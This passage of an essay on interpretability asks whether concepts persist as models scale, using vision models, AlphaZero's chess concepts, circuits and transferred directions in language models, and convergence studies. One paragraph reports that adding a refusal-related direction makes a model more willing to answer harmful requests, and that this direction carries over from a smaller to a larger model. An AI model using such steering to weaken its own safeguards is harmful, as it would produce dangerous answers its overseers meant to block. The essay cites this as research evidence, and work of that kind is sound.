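Vision transformers are a better test because attention lets them combine distant parts of an image from the first layer. Doshi and colleagues found that DINOv2's early layers still depended little on distant parts of the image, which suggests that starting with local information is useful even when the architecture doesn't require it. This evidence is only partial because a transformer still begins by cutting the image into small squares, and the experiment did not look for edge detectors. Training the same network on images without sharp boundaries would be more informative. If edge detectors still appeared, the architecture would be the more likely cause.

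Edges would probably last in either case, because nearly every image contains them and nearly every visual task can use them. Huang and colleagues' argument about competition for space implies that a network would give up such widely useful features last. The persistence of edges is therefore weak evidence about whether features that only a few tasks need would last.

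## Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

Moral concepts evaluate things, whereas edges and textures describe what an image contains. The best-studied evaluative concepts in a neural network come from chess, where players judge a position by the value of each side's pieces, the safety of the kings and how freely the pieces can move. DeepMind's AlphaZero plays far better than any person, so researchers can use it to check whether these concepts survive when a system surpasses the people who developed them.

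### The prediction that concepts become alien

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes why Chris Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI that studied the inner workings of neural networks, expected human concepts to survive only up to a point as models improve. The simplest models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Larger ones are confusing, on this view, because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. Still more capable models have clearer concepts, and Olah found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. He expected this trend to continue until roughly human ability, after which the concepts would be "still crisp but now quite alien". Hubinger warns that this is an interpretation and may not match what Olah believes.

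If the prediction is right, a model might have recognisable moral concepts only because it is passing through a stage near human ability. But the prediction leaves open whether alien concepts replace human ones, as the pessimist's argument requires, or exist alongside them.

AlphaZero suits the question because it began with random weights and learned by playing against itself. Its training included no human games, so it cannot have copied human concepts from them. Its network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move, along with a value that estimates the game's result from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). A search procedure then uses the network to explore possible continuations.

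### Reading chess concepts from the network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues trained AlphaZero for a million steps and probed the network's 20 layers at many checkpoints (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). They defined each concept by a formula. Some formulas came from Stockfish 8, a chess program with hand-written rules for evaluating positions. They wrote another 116 themselves, including one for whether a player can capture the opponent's queen.

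For each concept, layer and checkpoint, they fitted a probe that estimates the formula's result from the network's activations. They used up to 100,000 positions from human games and penalised probes that drew on many activations. They then tested the probe on new positions and, for concepts with a numerical score, calculated

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

Here, c is the formula's result for a position, g is the probe's estimate and c̄ is the average result. A probe that is always right scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

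Many concepts were hard to read from the network until about step 32,000. After that, r² rose quickly across roughly the first ten layers and then levelled off. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues' longer 2021 preprint reports that r² for Stockfish's overall score exceeded 0.75 after ten layers from step 64,000 onwards, and that concepts developed very similarly in a second training run. A few concepts, mostly about pawns, never became readable.

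A readable concept may still play no part in the network's evaluations. McGrath and colleagues therefore tested how well six Stockfish scores together could predict AlphaZero's value for a position:

v̂ = tanh(w·c + b)

The vector c contains the six scores, w contains their weights, b is a constant, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. The researchers put the scores on a common scale so that the weights would be comparable.

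| Concept | What it measures | When it gained weight |
|---|---|---|
| Material | value of the pieces | by step 2,000 |
| Space | territory a side controls | by step 2,000 |
| King safety | protection of the king | after step 8,000, mostly from 32,000 |
| Threats | attacks on enemy pieces | after step 8,000, mostly from 32,000 |
| Mobility | freedom of the pieces to move | after step 8,000, mostly from 32,000 |
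| Imbalance | adjustments for combinations of pieces | slightly at step 32,000, then almost none |

The researchers also fitted a version that used only the difference in the number of each kind of piece. Its weights show the value AlphaZero implicitly assigns to each piece, with a pawn counting as 1. Chess books traditionally give a knight or bishop 3 points, a rook 5 and a queen 9. AlphaZero's implied values came close to these after 128,000 training steps. Its values are averages over many positions, so it may assign a piece a very different value in a particular game.

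Such a formula shows that the concepts predict AlphaZero's evaluations, but not that the network uses them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, provide some evidence that it does. They took puzzles grouped by human strategic themes, found a direction for each theme and pushed the network's activations along it. This could make the network better at solving puzzles on that theme. The directions that helped most were those that had most reliably identified their theme in new positions.

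### Concepts that became harder to read

Two of the Stockfish scores became harder to read from AlphaZero as it grew stronger. The probes for the threats score improved during training and then got worse. The material score became harder to read from the later layers after about 100,000 steps.

These declines between checkpoints could be turnover. A decline from one layer to the next in a single network is different, because the network may calculate something early, use it and no longer need it. The preprint reports this pattern for threats, material and imbalance too, and suggests that the later layers either discard the information or encode it in a way that a linear probe cannot detect.

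Even the declines between checkpoints do not show that AlphaZero dropped the concepts. Stockfish's material score adjusts piece values to the position. According to the preprint, each side's plain piece count was easy to read at every layer throughout training, and the difference between the two counts became easier to read in deeper layers. The network therefore kept track of material but no longer matched some of Stockfish's adjustments.

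The threats score similarly combines many kinds of attack, weighted by how serious Stockfish's programmers considered them. Probes could accurately detect specific threats, such as a possible capture of the queen or checkmate on the next move. AlphaZero may therefore represent the same threats as Stockfish but weight them differently. Alternatively, it may spread the information over too many activations for a probe limited to a few.

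Stockfish's formulas are also an imperfect substitute for human judgement. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe's overall score differed most from Stockfish's. In all 12 of those where the probe's score was better for White than Stockfish's, White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange. Stockfish's formula can ignore this because the program's search works out exchanges separately. Any competent player would notice it, so the network's representation was probably closer to human judgement here than the formula was.

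Imbalance is the best candidate for a dropped concept. It could be decoded with probes from early layers but not from the last one, and by the end of training it had almost no weight in predicting AlphaZero's evaluations. But it never had much weight, so there is little evidence that it contributed to AlphaZero's earlier success.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, compared four checkpoints by examining games between them before seeing the other results. He judged that the network had only a crude grasp of material at step 16,000 and a solid one at step 32,000, when it won all 100 games against the earlier version but still underestimated attacks on the king. By step 128,000 it could tell much better which attacks would succeed, so it sometimes accepted material that its opponent had sacrificed for an attack, defended well and won. The stronger versions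 still valued material but had learned when something else matters more.

### Concepts missing from human games

Probes for human concepts cannot find concepts that people lack. To look for those, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, started from AlphaZero's search, which compares possible continuations. They assumed that AlphaZero prefers one continuation to another because of some concept, and that this concept corresponds to a direction v in the network's activations. They found v by solving

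minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred continuation and of a worse one. The constraint requires the preferred continuation to score at least as high along v as the worse one after every move. The researchers reversed this constraint for plans that avoid something. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's coordinates, keeps the concept simple. To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late, the researchers used only positions where a stronger and a weaker version chose different moves.

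This produced many candidates, including known concepts and some that applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues first filtered them by teachability. For the student, they chose an earlier checkpoint that agreed with AlphaZero's best move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of these positions, tested it on others, and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

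The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each remaining direction from the network's activations, using AlphaZero's games and human games separately. They kept a direction only if the error was consistently smaller with AlphaZero's games, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters. The novelty filter finds patterns that are less typical of human games, but a grandmaster might understand an idea that rarely comes up in play.

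Four leading grandmasters, all current or former world champions according to Schut and colleagues, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each grandmaster worked on puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then worked on new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
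| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. With four puzzles per concept in each round, one lucky answer changes a concept's score by 25 percentage points. The grandmasters may also have simply learned to look for counterintuitive moves. A comparison group that studied random AlphaZero positions would have tested this, but only the student networks had one. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

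The examples suggest that the new concepts build on familiar ones. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to drive it away, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's defences. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen, worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop, worth 6 together, and still stand better. Without the pawn's advance, the sacrifice would have lost. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing material, but the grandmaster had not thought of combining them here.

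### Mostly additions

AlphaZero largely kept the basic human concepts, including piece values and specific threats. It may have rebuilt the broader judgements that combine them, though some of the evidence for this is its disagreement with Stockfish's formulas. It also added concepts that seem to be rare or missing in human play. Overall, it mainly added to its earlier concepts, and there is little evidence that it dropped anything that had helped it win.

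AlphaZero's priorities did change. In a preprint, Schut and colleagues describe it as often giving less weight to material than people do and more to space and active pieces. This does not always mean that people are mistaken, since both choices can be sensible for the player who makes them. A person who is ahead may simplify the position to avoid errors when tired or short of time, while AlphaZero has no such reason to simplify.

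The evidence from AlphaZero partly supports Olah's prediction. AlphaZero seems to have concepts that people had not thought of, a small example of what philosophers of science call unconceived alternatives. Grandmasters could apparently learn some of them, so these were not completely alien. However, the teachability filter favoured concepts that are easy to learn, and the method could find only those that correspond to a single direction. McGrath and colleagues also broke the network's activations into parts without using human labels, and most of the parts in the later layers remain unexplained. Some of these could be the alien concepts Olah expected, or the method may just have separated them badly.

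### What chess has that morality may lack

The rules of chess determine who has won, whatever the players think. AlphaZero's training repeatedly compares its evaluations with the results of games, so if a concept leads it to misjudge positions, training tends to correct the error. Under this training, AlphaZero arrived at human piece values without ever seeing a human game, which is good evidence that those values track something real about the chances of winning.

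A language model, by contrast, usually succeeds on moral questions by agreeing with people. A later model may keep a concept of cruelty just because people still use it, or lose the concept because training stopped rewarding it. Neither outcome tests the concept against anything like the result of a game.

Philosophers disagree about whether morality has any comparable standard. If the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, we could at least in principle test moral concepts against that result. But many philosophers reject that view, and some deny that there are moral facts at all. Moral concepts can also help us decide which goals are worth pursuing. In chess the rules set the goal, so AlphaZero could discover that material matters less than people thought, but it could not discover that checkmate was the wrong aim.

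Even in chess, the standard of winning settles only the choices that affect the result. Many experts consider two of Black's replies in the Ruy Lopez opening equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, while the remaining two strongly preferred the alternative. If no independent standard exists for moral questions, a model's moral concepts may be more like these preferences than like piece values.

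## Circuits and directions that carry over from small language models to large ones

Comparing separately trained models is a better test of persistence than comparing checkpoints, because each model learns its methods from scratch. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) makes the most detailed comparison of this kind, using Pythia models of different sizes.

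### The same algorithm in different attention heads

Tigges and colleagues compared circuits, which are sets of connected components in a network that each carry out one task. Many of these components are attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones. Each layer of a transformer has several heads, and each head moves its own kind of information. To find a circuit, the researchers estimated how much each connection mattered, then looked for the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance on the task.

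They studied four tasks: making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a pronoun to fit a name, completing a span of years with a later year, and identifying the indirect object of a sentence. The last is the best understood. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In Pythia, the circuit works in three steps:

1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads register that "John" has appeared twice.
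2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) pass on which name was repeated and where, which directs later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads pick out "Mary" and copy it to the end of the sentence as the prediction. Copy-suppression heads lower the probability of "John".

A network could do the task differently, for example by classifying the order of the names and picking the first or second name accordingly. The claim that several models follow these three steps is therefore more specific than the claim that they all get the answer right.

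To check whether a model followed the steps, Tigges and colleagues removed the heads responsible for each one and calculated

score = effect of removing these heads / effect of removing every component that could influence the same step

They did this for models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many checkpoints after the circuit had formed. The scores were generally above 50% and stayed fairly steady. Those for the name-mover and copy-suppression heads were above 70%.

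The individual heads were much less stable. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which responds to an item such as "Thursday" by making "Friday" more likely, lost this function towards the end of training, as a head in layer 11 took on more of it. Performance barely changed in either case. Someone who tracked only the layer 4 head would wrongly conclude that the model had dropped something useful, because the algorithm had moved to other heads.

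Larger models tended to keep more of the same components between checkpoints. The name-mover heads formed at a similar point in all of them, after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens.

The circuits differ somewhat between model sizes. The circuit in Pythia-160M lacks the duplicate-token heads found in the larger models' circuits. Larger models also tend to have more components in their circuits (with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task). On a different task, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the circuit took up 29–32% of the connections in Pythia-70M but only about 3% in Pythia-1.4B. A circuit can gain components while taking up a smaller share of the network, because a larger network has far more connections in total. With a score just above 50%, other components could also contribute nearly as much as the ones in the three steps, so larger models may have added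 to the algorithm as well as kept it.

### Models from other families

All the Pythia models learned from the same text and have nearly the same architecture, which might explain why they share an algorithm. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and OLMoE on the indirect-object task. Each has about a billion active parameters, though OLMoE sends each token through only some of its parameters. Xu identified heads by what they attend to, removed one type at a time and recorded the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

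| Heads removed | Pythia-1B | OLMo-1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90% | 88% | 59% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |

The most important type of head differed in each model. Xu also tested three other tasks, and no two of the twelve task-model combinations depended on the same type of head to a similar degree.

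This seems to contradict the result for Pythia, where name movers were central, but part of the conflict comes from the method. When Xu removed the name-mover and S-inhibition heads from Pythia-1B together, accuracy fell to 38% and the model scored the wrong name higher on average. Each type can apparently compensate for the loss of the other, so removing one at a time understates what they do. Accuracy is also an incomplete measure, since removing the S-inhibition heads from OLMoE left its accuracy unchanged but cut the margin by which it scored the right name above the wrong one by three quarters. Xu's set-up also calls for some caution, because GPT-2 small mostly failed the task, even though researchers first worked out the circuit in that model.

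Even so, the differences between families are too large for method alone to explain. The models contain similar kinds of heads but rely on them to different degrees. The Pythia models largely kept the algorithm, but the change between families looks more like rebuilding.

### Matching groups of features

Circuits describe how a model does one task. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked instead whether models arrange their features in similar ways. They paired autoencoder features by correlation, as in the comparison of Pythia with Mamba, then compared the directions of the paired features using two measures.

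The first, SVCCA, finds weighted combinations of the main dimensions in each model that rise and fall together across the pairs, and averages their correlations. The second, RSA, measures whether features that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other. Between middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the researchers paired the same features at random. RSA was only 0.195, though random pairing gave almost zero. SVCCA can stay high when one model stretches some dimensions relative to the other, but stretching changes the distances that RSA compares. The larger model therefore seems to preserve much of the linear structure but not the exact distances between features.

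Lan and colleagues also compared groups of features whose most activating words belonged to one subject. The table gives SVCCA scores for two pairs of models, one differing in size and the other in generation, with the scores for shuffled pairs in brackets.

| Subject | Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M | Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.12) |
| Countries | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.39 (0.17) |
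| Calendar | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Time | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.46 (0.06) |
| People and roles | 0.50 (0.15) | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Nature | 0.50 (0.12) | 0.30 (0.11) |

Emotions matched well in both comparisons, which is encouraging for moral concepts because many are closely tied to emotions. But this result comes from 24 features in one comparison and 35 in the other, selected by keywords such as "rage". The score for countries in the Gemma models was not statistically distinguishable from shuffling.

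These high scores show that the matched features are arranged similarly, but not how many features survive. Lan and colleagues discarded features for punctuation and spaces, pairs whose top words had nothing in common, and cases where several features matched the same one, which typically left only about 20% of the pairs. Some of the rest may be missing because of the autoencoders used to find features, since even two autoencoders trained on the same model disagree about many of them.

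### Moving directions into a larger model

A more direct test is to take a direction that works in a small model and see if it works in a large one. Sawmya and colleagues started from the large model's features, but starting from the small model suits the pessimist's question better, because a feature that the large model lacks should fail to transfer.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted a linear map plus a constant between the activations of a smaller and a larger model from the same family. They first tested the map by running text through the early layers of the smaller model, mapping the activations across and passing them through the later layers of the larger model. With GPT-2 small and medium, the prediction loss was 3.08, about the same as for the small model alone (3.07) but worse than for the medium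 one (2.77). With Gemma-2-2B and 9B, it was 3.28, worse than for either model alone (2.52 and 2.36). A linear map therefore carries over much of what the small model represents, but not everything the large model uses to predict text.

Individual directions often transferred better. Probes trained on Pythia-70M were about as accurate on Pythia-160M's mapped activations as probes trained on Pythia-160M itself. Directions that make Gemma answer in a particular language also transferred between the two sizes, but some worked nearly as well as the receiving model's own directions while others hardly worked at all. Results were better for more common languages. Directions for following instructions about format transferred less well.

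Chen and colleagues then tested which features transfer. They rewrote sentences to keep the structure but change the meaning, so that "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called a feature structural if it was active on every version and semantic if it was not. A feature for the last comma in a list, for example, is structural. In GPT-2, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or badly. A feature for cruelty would be semantic, so the average transfer success is a poor guide to whether it would carry over.

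Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that such maps exist because models trained on similar text draw on one shared set of features. They tested a refusal-related direction, the difference between a model's average activations for harmless and harmful requests. Adding it makes the model more willing to answer harmful requests. The direction mapped from Gemma-2-2B had about the same effect in Gemma-2-9B as the larger model's own, although each average covered only 15 responses. The effects of mapped and native directions were also highly correlated on most of the multiple-choice tasks tested. They note that a concurrent study by another group got mixed or negative results with linear maps, and they leave open whether directions would transfer across a much larger gap in size.

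Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tested a much larger gap in model size. Models that reason step by step often stop to recheck their work, and Vitenko found a direction in Qwen3-1.7B that reduces this rechecking. On 400 mathematics questions, it shortened the 1.7B model's output by 30%. Mapped into models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters, it shortened their output by 32%, 30% and 35%. Random directions sent through the same maps made the output slightly longer. Vitenko had to tune the strength of the intervention for each model, and on competition problems accuracy fell by 3 to 7 percentage points at every size, perhaps because some of the lost checks were useful.

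Reading the larger models worked less well than steering them. Vitenko had trained a tool to describe the 1.7B model's activations in words and then rebuild the activations from the description. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the rebuilt activations scored 0.63 for the 1.7B model, 0.33 for the 8B model and 0.39 for the 30B model. The descriptions mostly reflected the text the models had read, and only weakly reflected how the larger model differed from the smaller one in its tendency to start checking. A tool built for a small model could therefore miss what is new or different in a large one.

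Most of these experiments stay within one family, partly because models that divide text into different tokens are hard to compare. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) proposes getting around this by rebuilding a direction in an unfamiliar model from that model's activations on a shared set of texts. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) moved emotion directions between three families of vision-language models. When one of the models was Ministral-3, the two models' original directions had almost nothing in common, but a fitted map made directions from one work in the other. Mapping did not help every pair of models.

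### When the map creates the match

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any algorithm to any network that solves the same task. In its experiments, a flexible non-linear map perfectly matched a simple algorithm for the indirect-object task to Pythia models, even those with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model had finished training.

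The experiments by Chen, Bello and Vitenko all used linear maps, so this result does not directly undermine them. But a successful connection between two networks can still be misleading. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) connected image classifiers to networks trained on entirely different tasks, and even to random noise arranged in clusters, and the combinations still worked. Presumably the map only has to send each cluster to a place that the classifier associates with one label. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes such false matches to the usual test's failure to check which differences between inputs each network ignores.

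The best way to keep the map from learning the concept from its training examples is to fit it on unrelated material. The study of emotions used neutral faces or ordinary photographs for this reason. Random maps and directions are a further check. If a mapped direction passes these tests, the larger model very probably has something that responds to it in the right way, though the model might still rely on other features when nobody is steering it.

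The choice of tasks also biases these studies towards finding persistence. Researchers can compare circuits only on tasks the small model can do, and they usually transfer directions that already work in the small model. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. Comparing the areas of countries may be one such task, since the small OLMo-2 models never learned the method that the largest one used.

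## Whether separately trained models grow more alike with scale

If models become more similar as they improve, each generation should change less than the last. Heavy turnover among early models would then be weak evidence about how much current ones will change. But it would also mean that early models differed from whatever later ones are approaching, which is part of the pessimist's claim. The realists whom Laudan attacked similarly held that successive scientific theories converge on the truth.

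### Two hypotheses about convergence

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks with different data and purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The title refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Here, the shadows are images and text. Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models and found that those that did well on many tasks had similar representations, while weaker ones varied more. They also gave photographs to image models and the matching captions to language models, and found that better language models arranged the captions more like the image models arranged the photographs. They suggest that models converge because fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks favour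 simple solutions.

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that most physical systems allow short summaries of whatever matters at a distance, that everyday human concepts are these summaries, and that many kinds of learning system will arrive at roughly the same ones. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) gives the example of a gear. The gear contains a huge number of moving atoms, but we need only its angle to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. If the hypothesis is right, a better model should keep most of our concepts.

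### Measuring similarity

Researchers mostly use two measures. For neighbour overlap, they take n inputs and find the k nearest neighbours of each input in both models:

overlap = average over inputs of (number of shared neighbours / k)

For centred kernel alignment (CKA), they subtract the average activation and then calculate the dot product of every pair of inputs. This gives one table of numbers for each model, K and L, which they compare as follows:

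CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

Both measures run from 0 to 1. Suppose two very simple models place six words along a line:

| | dog | wolf | car | van | apple | pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Model B | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

Every word has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap for k = 1 is 1. But model A puts the vehicles in the middle, while model B puts the animals there. This difference lowers CKA, a global measure, to 0.26 but doesn't affect the neighbour overlap, which is local. For points on a line, CKA is the squared correlation between their positions.

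Even unrelated models score above zero. If we shuffled model B's words at random, both measures would average 0.2, so a CKA of 0.26 is barely better than chance.

### Correcting for chance

In Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the central criticism is that larger models can look more similar purely by chance. For neighbour overlap, the chance level is k/(n − 1) whatever the size of the model. Huh and colleagues used ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, so theirs was about 0.01. (Their scores for language and image models reached only 0.16, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or real disagreement.)

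The chance level of CKA depends on how many dimensions the activations vary along. If they effectively vary along p dimensions in one model and q in the other, the average score after shuffling n inputs is √(pq)/(n − 1). With 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01 for two models that vary along 10 dimensions and about 0.1 for two that vary along 100. Larger models tend to have wider layers, which can raise p and q. They also have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Comparing more pairs raises the highest score expected by chance.

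To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption belonged to which image and recalculated the highest score many times. They then found the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded, and converted the real score s into

calibrated score = max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

A score no better than the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score remains 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of language and image models. Before calibration, CKA rose with the language models' ability, with a correlation of 0.86. Calibration cut this correlation to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. As the language models improved, which inputs were neighbours increasingly matched between the paired models, but how far apart the inputs were did not. They therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models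 converge on local neighbourhoods.

### Is the convergence only local?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. CKA is global and depends on distances, while neighbour overlap is local and does not depend on them. The paper adds a measure that is global but does not depend on distances. It is based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. In the six-word example, the two models' trees share three of their five links: dog to wolf, car to van and apple to pear.

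After calibration, tree overlap grew with model size much as neighbour overlap did, and the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.97 across the 204 pairs. You et al. then reduced the weight of each shared link or neighbour according to how much the two models disagreed about its length. With the penalty set so that a 10% disagreement would reduce the weight to 0.39, the local score fell to 39% of its original value and the global score to 35%. The growth with size also weakened as they made the test stricter. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

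Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the tree measure is less global than it seems. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so models that give inputs the same nearest neighbours will share much of their trees. These nearest-neighbour links account for all three shared links in the six-word example and about 88% of those shared by the real models. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grew with model size.

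Their other criticism concerns the calibration. When the score is the highest across all pairs of layers, the pair with the highest chance level tends to set the threshold, even if a different pair produced the real score. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large one scores 0.45 with a threshold of 0.25. Their calibrated scores are 0.33 and 0.27, so the large model looks less similar after calibration. Shi and colleagues measured how CKA changed with size in four families of language models. In the table, 1 means that the score rose with every increase in size, and −1 means that it fell with every increase.

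| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend held in Pythia, where the real score grew faster than the threshold. Calibration did not reverse the trend in any of the four families when Shi and colleagues used only the middle layer or only the last one. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

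That seems right, although their explanation is incomplete. They expected the LLaMA-1 trend to keep its direction if they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the highest score, but it reversed with that method too. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA also had only three sizes each, which is too few to establish a firm trend.

The evidence for local convergence is less secure than the other studies suggest, because it depends heavily on one step of data preparation. Huh and colleagues limited extreme activation values before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues left out this step for the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the trend in neighbour overlap went from 0.84 to −0.92.

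### How fine the agreement is

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the choice of inputs matters too. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison of images and captions with many more examples to choose neighbours from. An image model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours with 1,024 examples, but 0.8% with 15 million. In a small collection, both models might match a photograph of a car with the only other car, but when the collection is large, the image model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make.

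The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. Shi and colleagues therefore attribute the fall at least partly to the test becoming finer. This supports Koepke and colleagues' conclusion that image and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. Koepke and colleagues also found that, contrary to the earlier trend, recent language models that did better on reasoning tests did not match the image model more closely.

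Agreement among language models matters more for turnover in those models, and it extends to much finer detail. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models long descriptions of photographs and compared how each model arranged the descriptions within a category, such as a breed of dog. Correlations between models from different families ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. So separately trained language models can agree closely even about details, but they also learn from much of the same text.

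### The world or shared human data

The main philosophical objection comes from this overlap. Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo all draw on web pages, books and Wikipedia. Just as two students with the same textbook will agree even where it is wrong, these models may be converging on human records of the world, including the errors and omissions in those records.

Shared architecture may also contribute to the similarity between models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. A high score therefore does not prove that the models learned anything in common. Training might replace similarities that come from the architecture with others that come from the data, so the lower score does not show that training only makes models less alike.

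The best reply to the shared-data objection is that models also agree when they learn from different kinds of data. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) makes this reply about image models and language models, which have few training examples in common. For example, Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in photographs, and colour words by how text models represent them. The two arrangements were roughly the same, and both resembled the way people perceive colours. Pixels contain no words, so the arrangement based on photographs could not have come from text.

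An artificial world allows a cleaner test because researchers know exactly what generated the data. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) reports that models trained on entirely different tasks in the same artificial world developed similar representations. Training in the same world can therefore be enough to make models' representations similar, at least in a simple case.

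With real data, however, people decide what to photograph and what to write about, so images and text may share human biases even when they share no examples. *Displacement Geometry* treats how to separate the effects of shared data from those of a shared world as an open problem. I find the reply persuasive for colours and common objects, where physical facts constrain both photographs and text. The reply is much weaker for moral concepts. Huh and colleagues concede that an image could hardly convey a sentence such as "I believe in the freedom of speech". A photograph can show someone taking a wallet, but often not whether it belongs to them. So for most moral concepts, there is no second kind of data that could confirm what models learn from text.

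The objection matters less if "something real" means only a stable pattern in human moral judgement. Human writing is then a reasonable place to learn that pattern, though what people publish may differ from what they would judge on reflection.

Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that even if the world causes two models to develop the same internal state, their similarity doesn't settle what that state represents. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a state that usually responds to dogs might also respond to a horse in poor light. We could say that it represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or that it represents dogs and badly lit horses and is always right. Two models could share this state and give the same responses, so comparing them wouldn't show which description is correct. In their view, we need to examine how the rest of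 each network uses the state. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models trained on images and text become alike, but argues that the Platonic explanation is unmotivated.

### What follows for a single concept

Even if future work establishes global convergence, a particular concept could still disappear, because similarity scores are averages. If five of 1,024 inputs involve cruelty, two models could share no neighbours for those five, and their overlap would fall by at most 0.005. CKA can also hide a difference, because it gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most. In Koepke and colleagues' comparison of images and descriptions, three directions accounted for 80% of the weight. A moral concept that varies along a minor direction would hardly affect the score.

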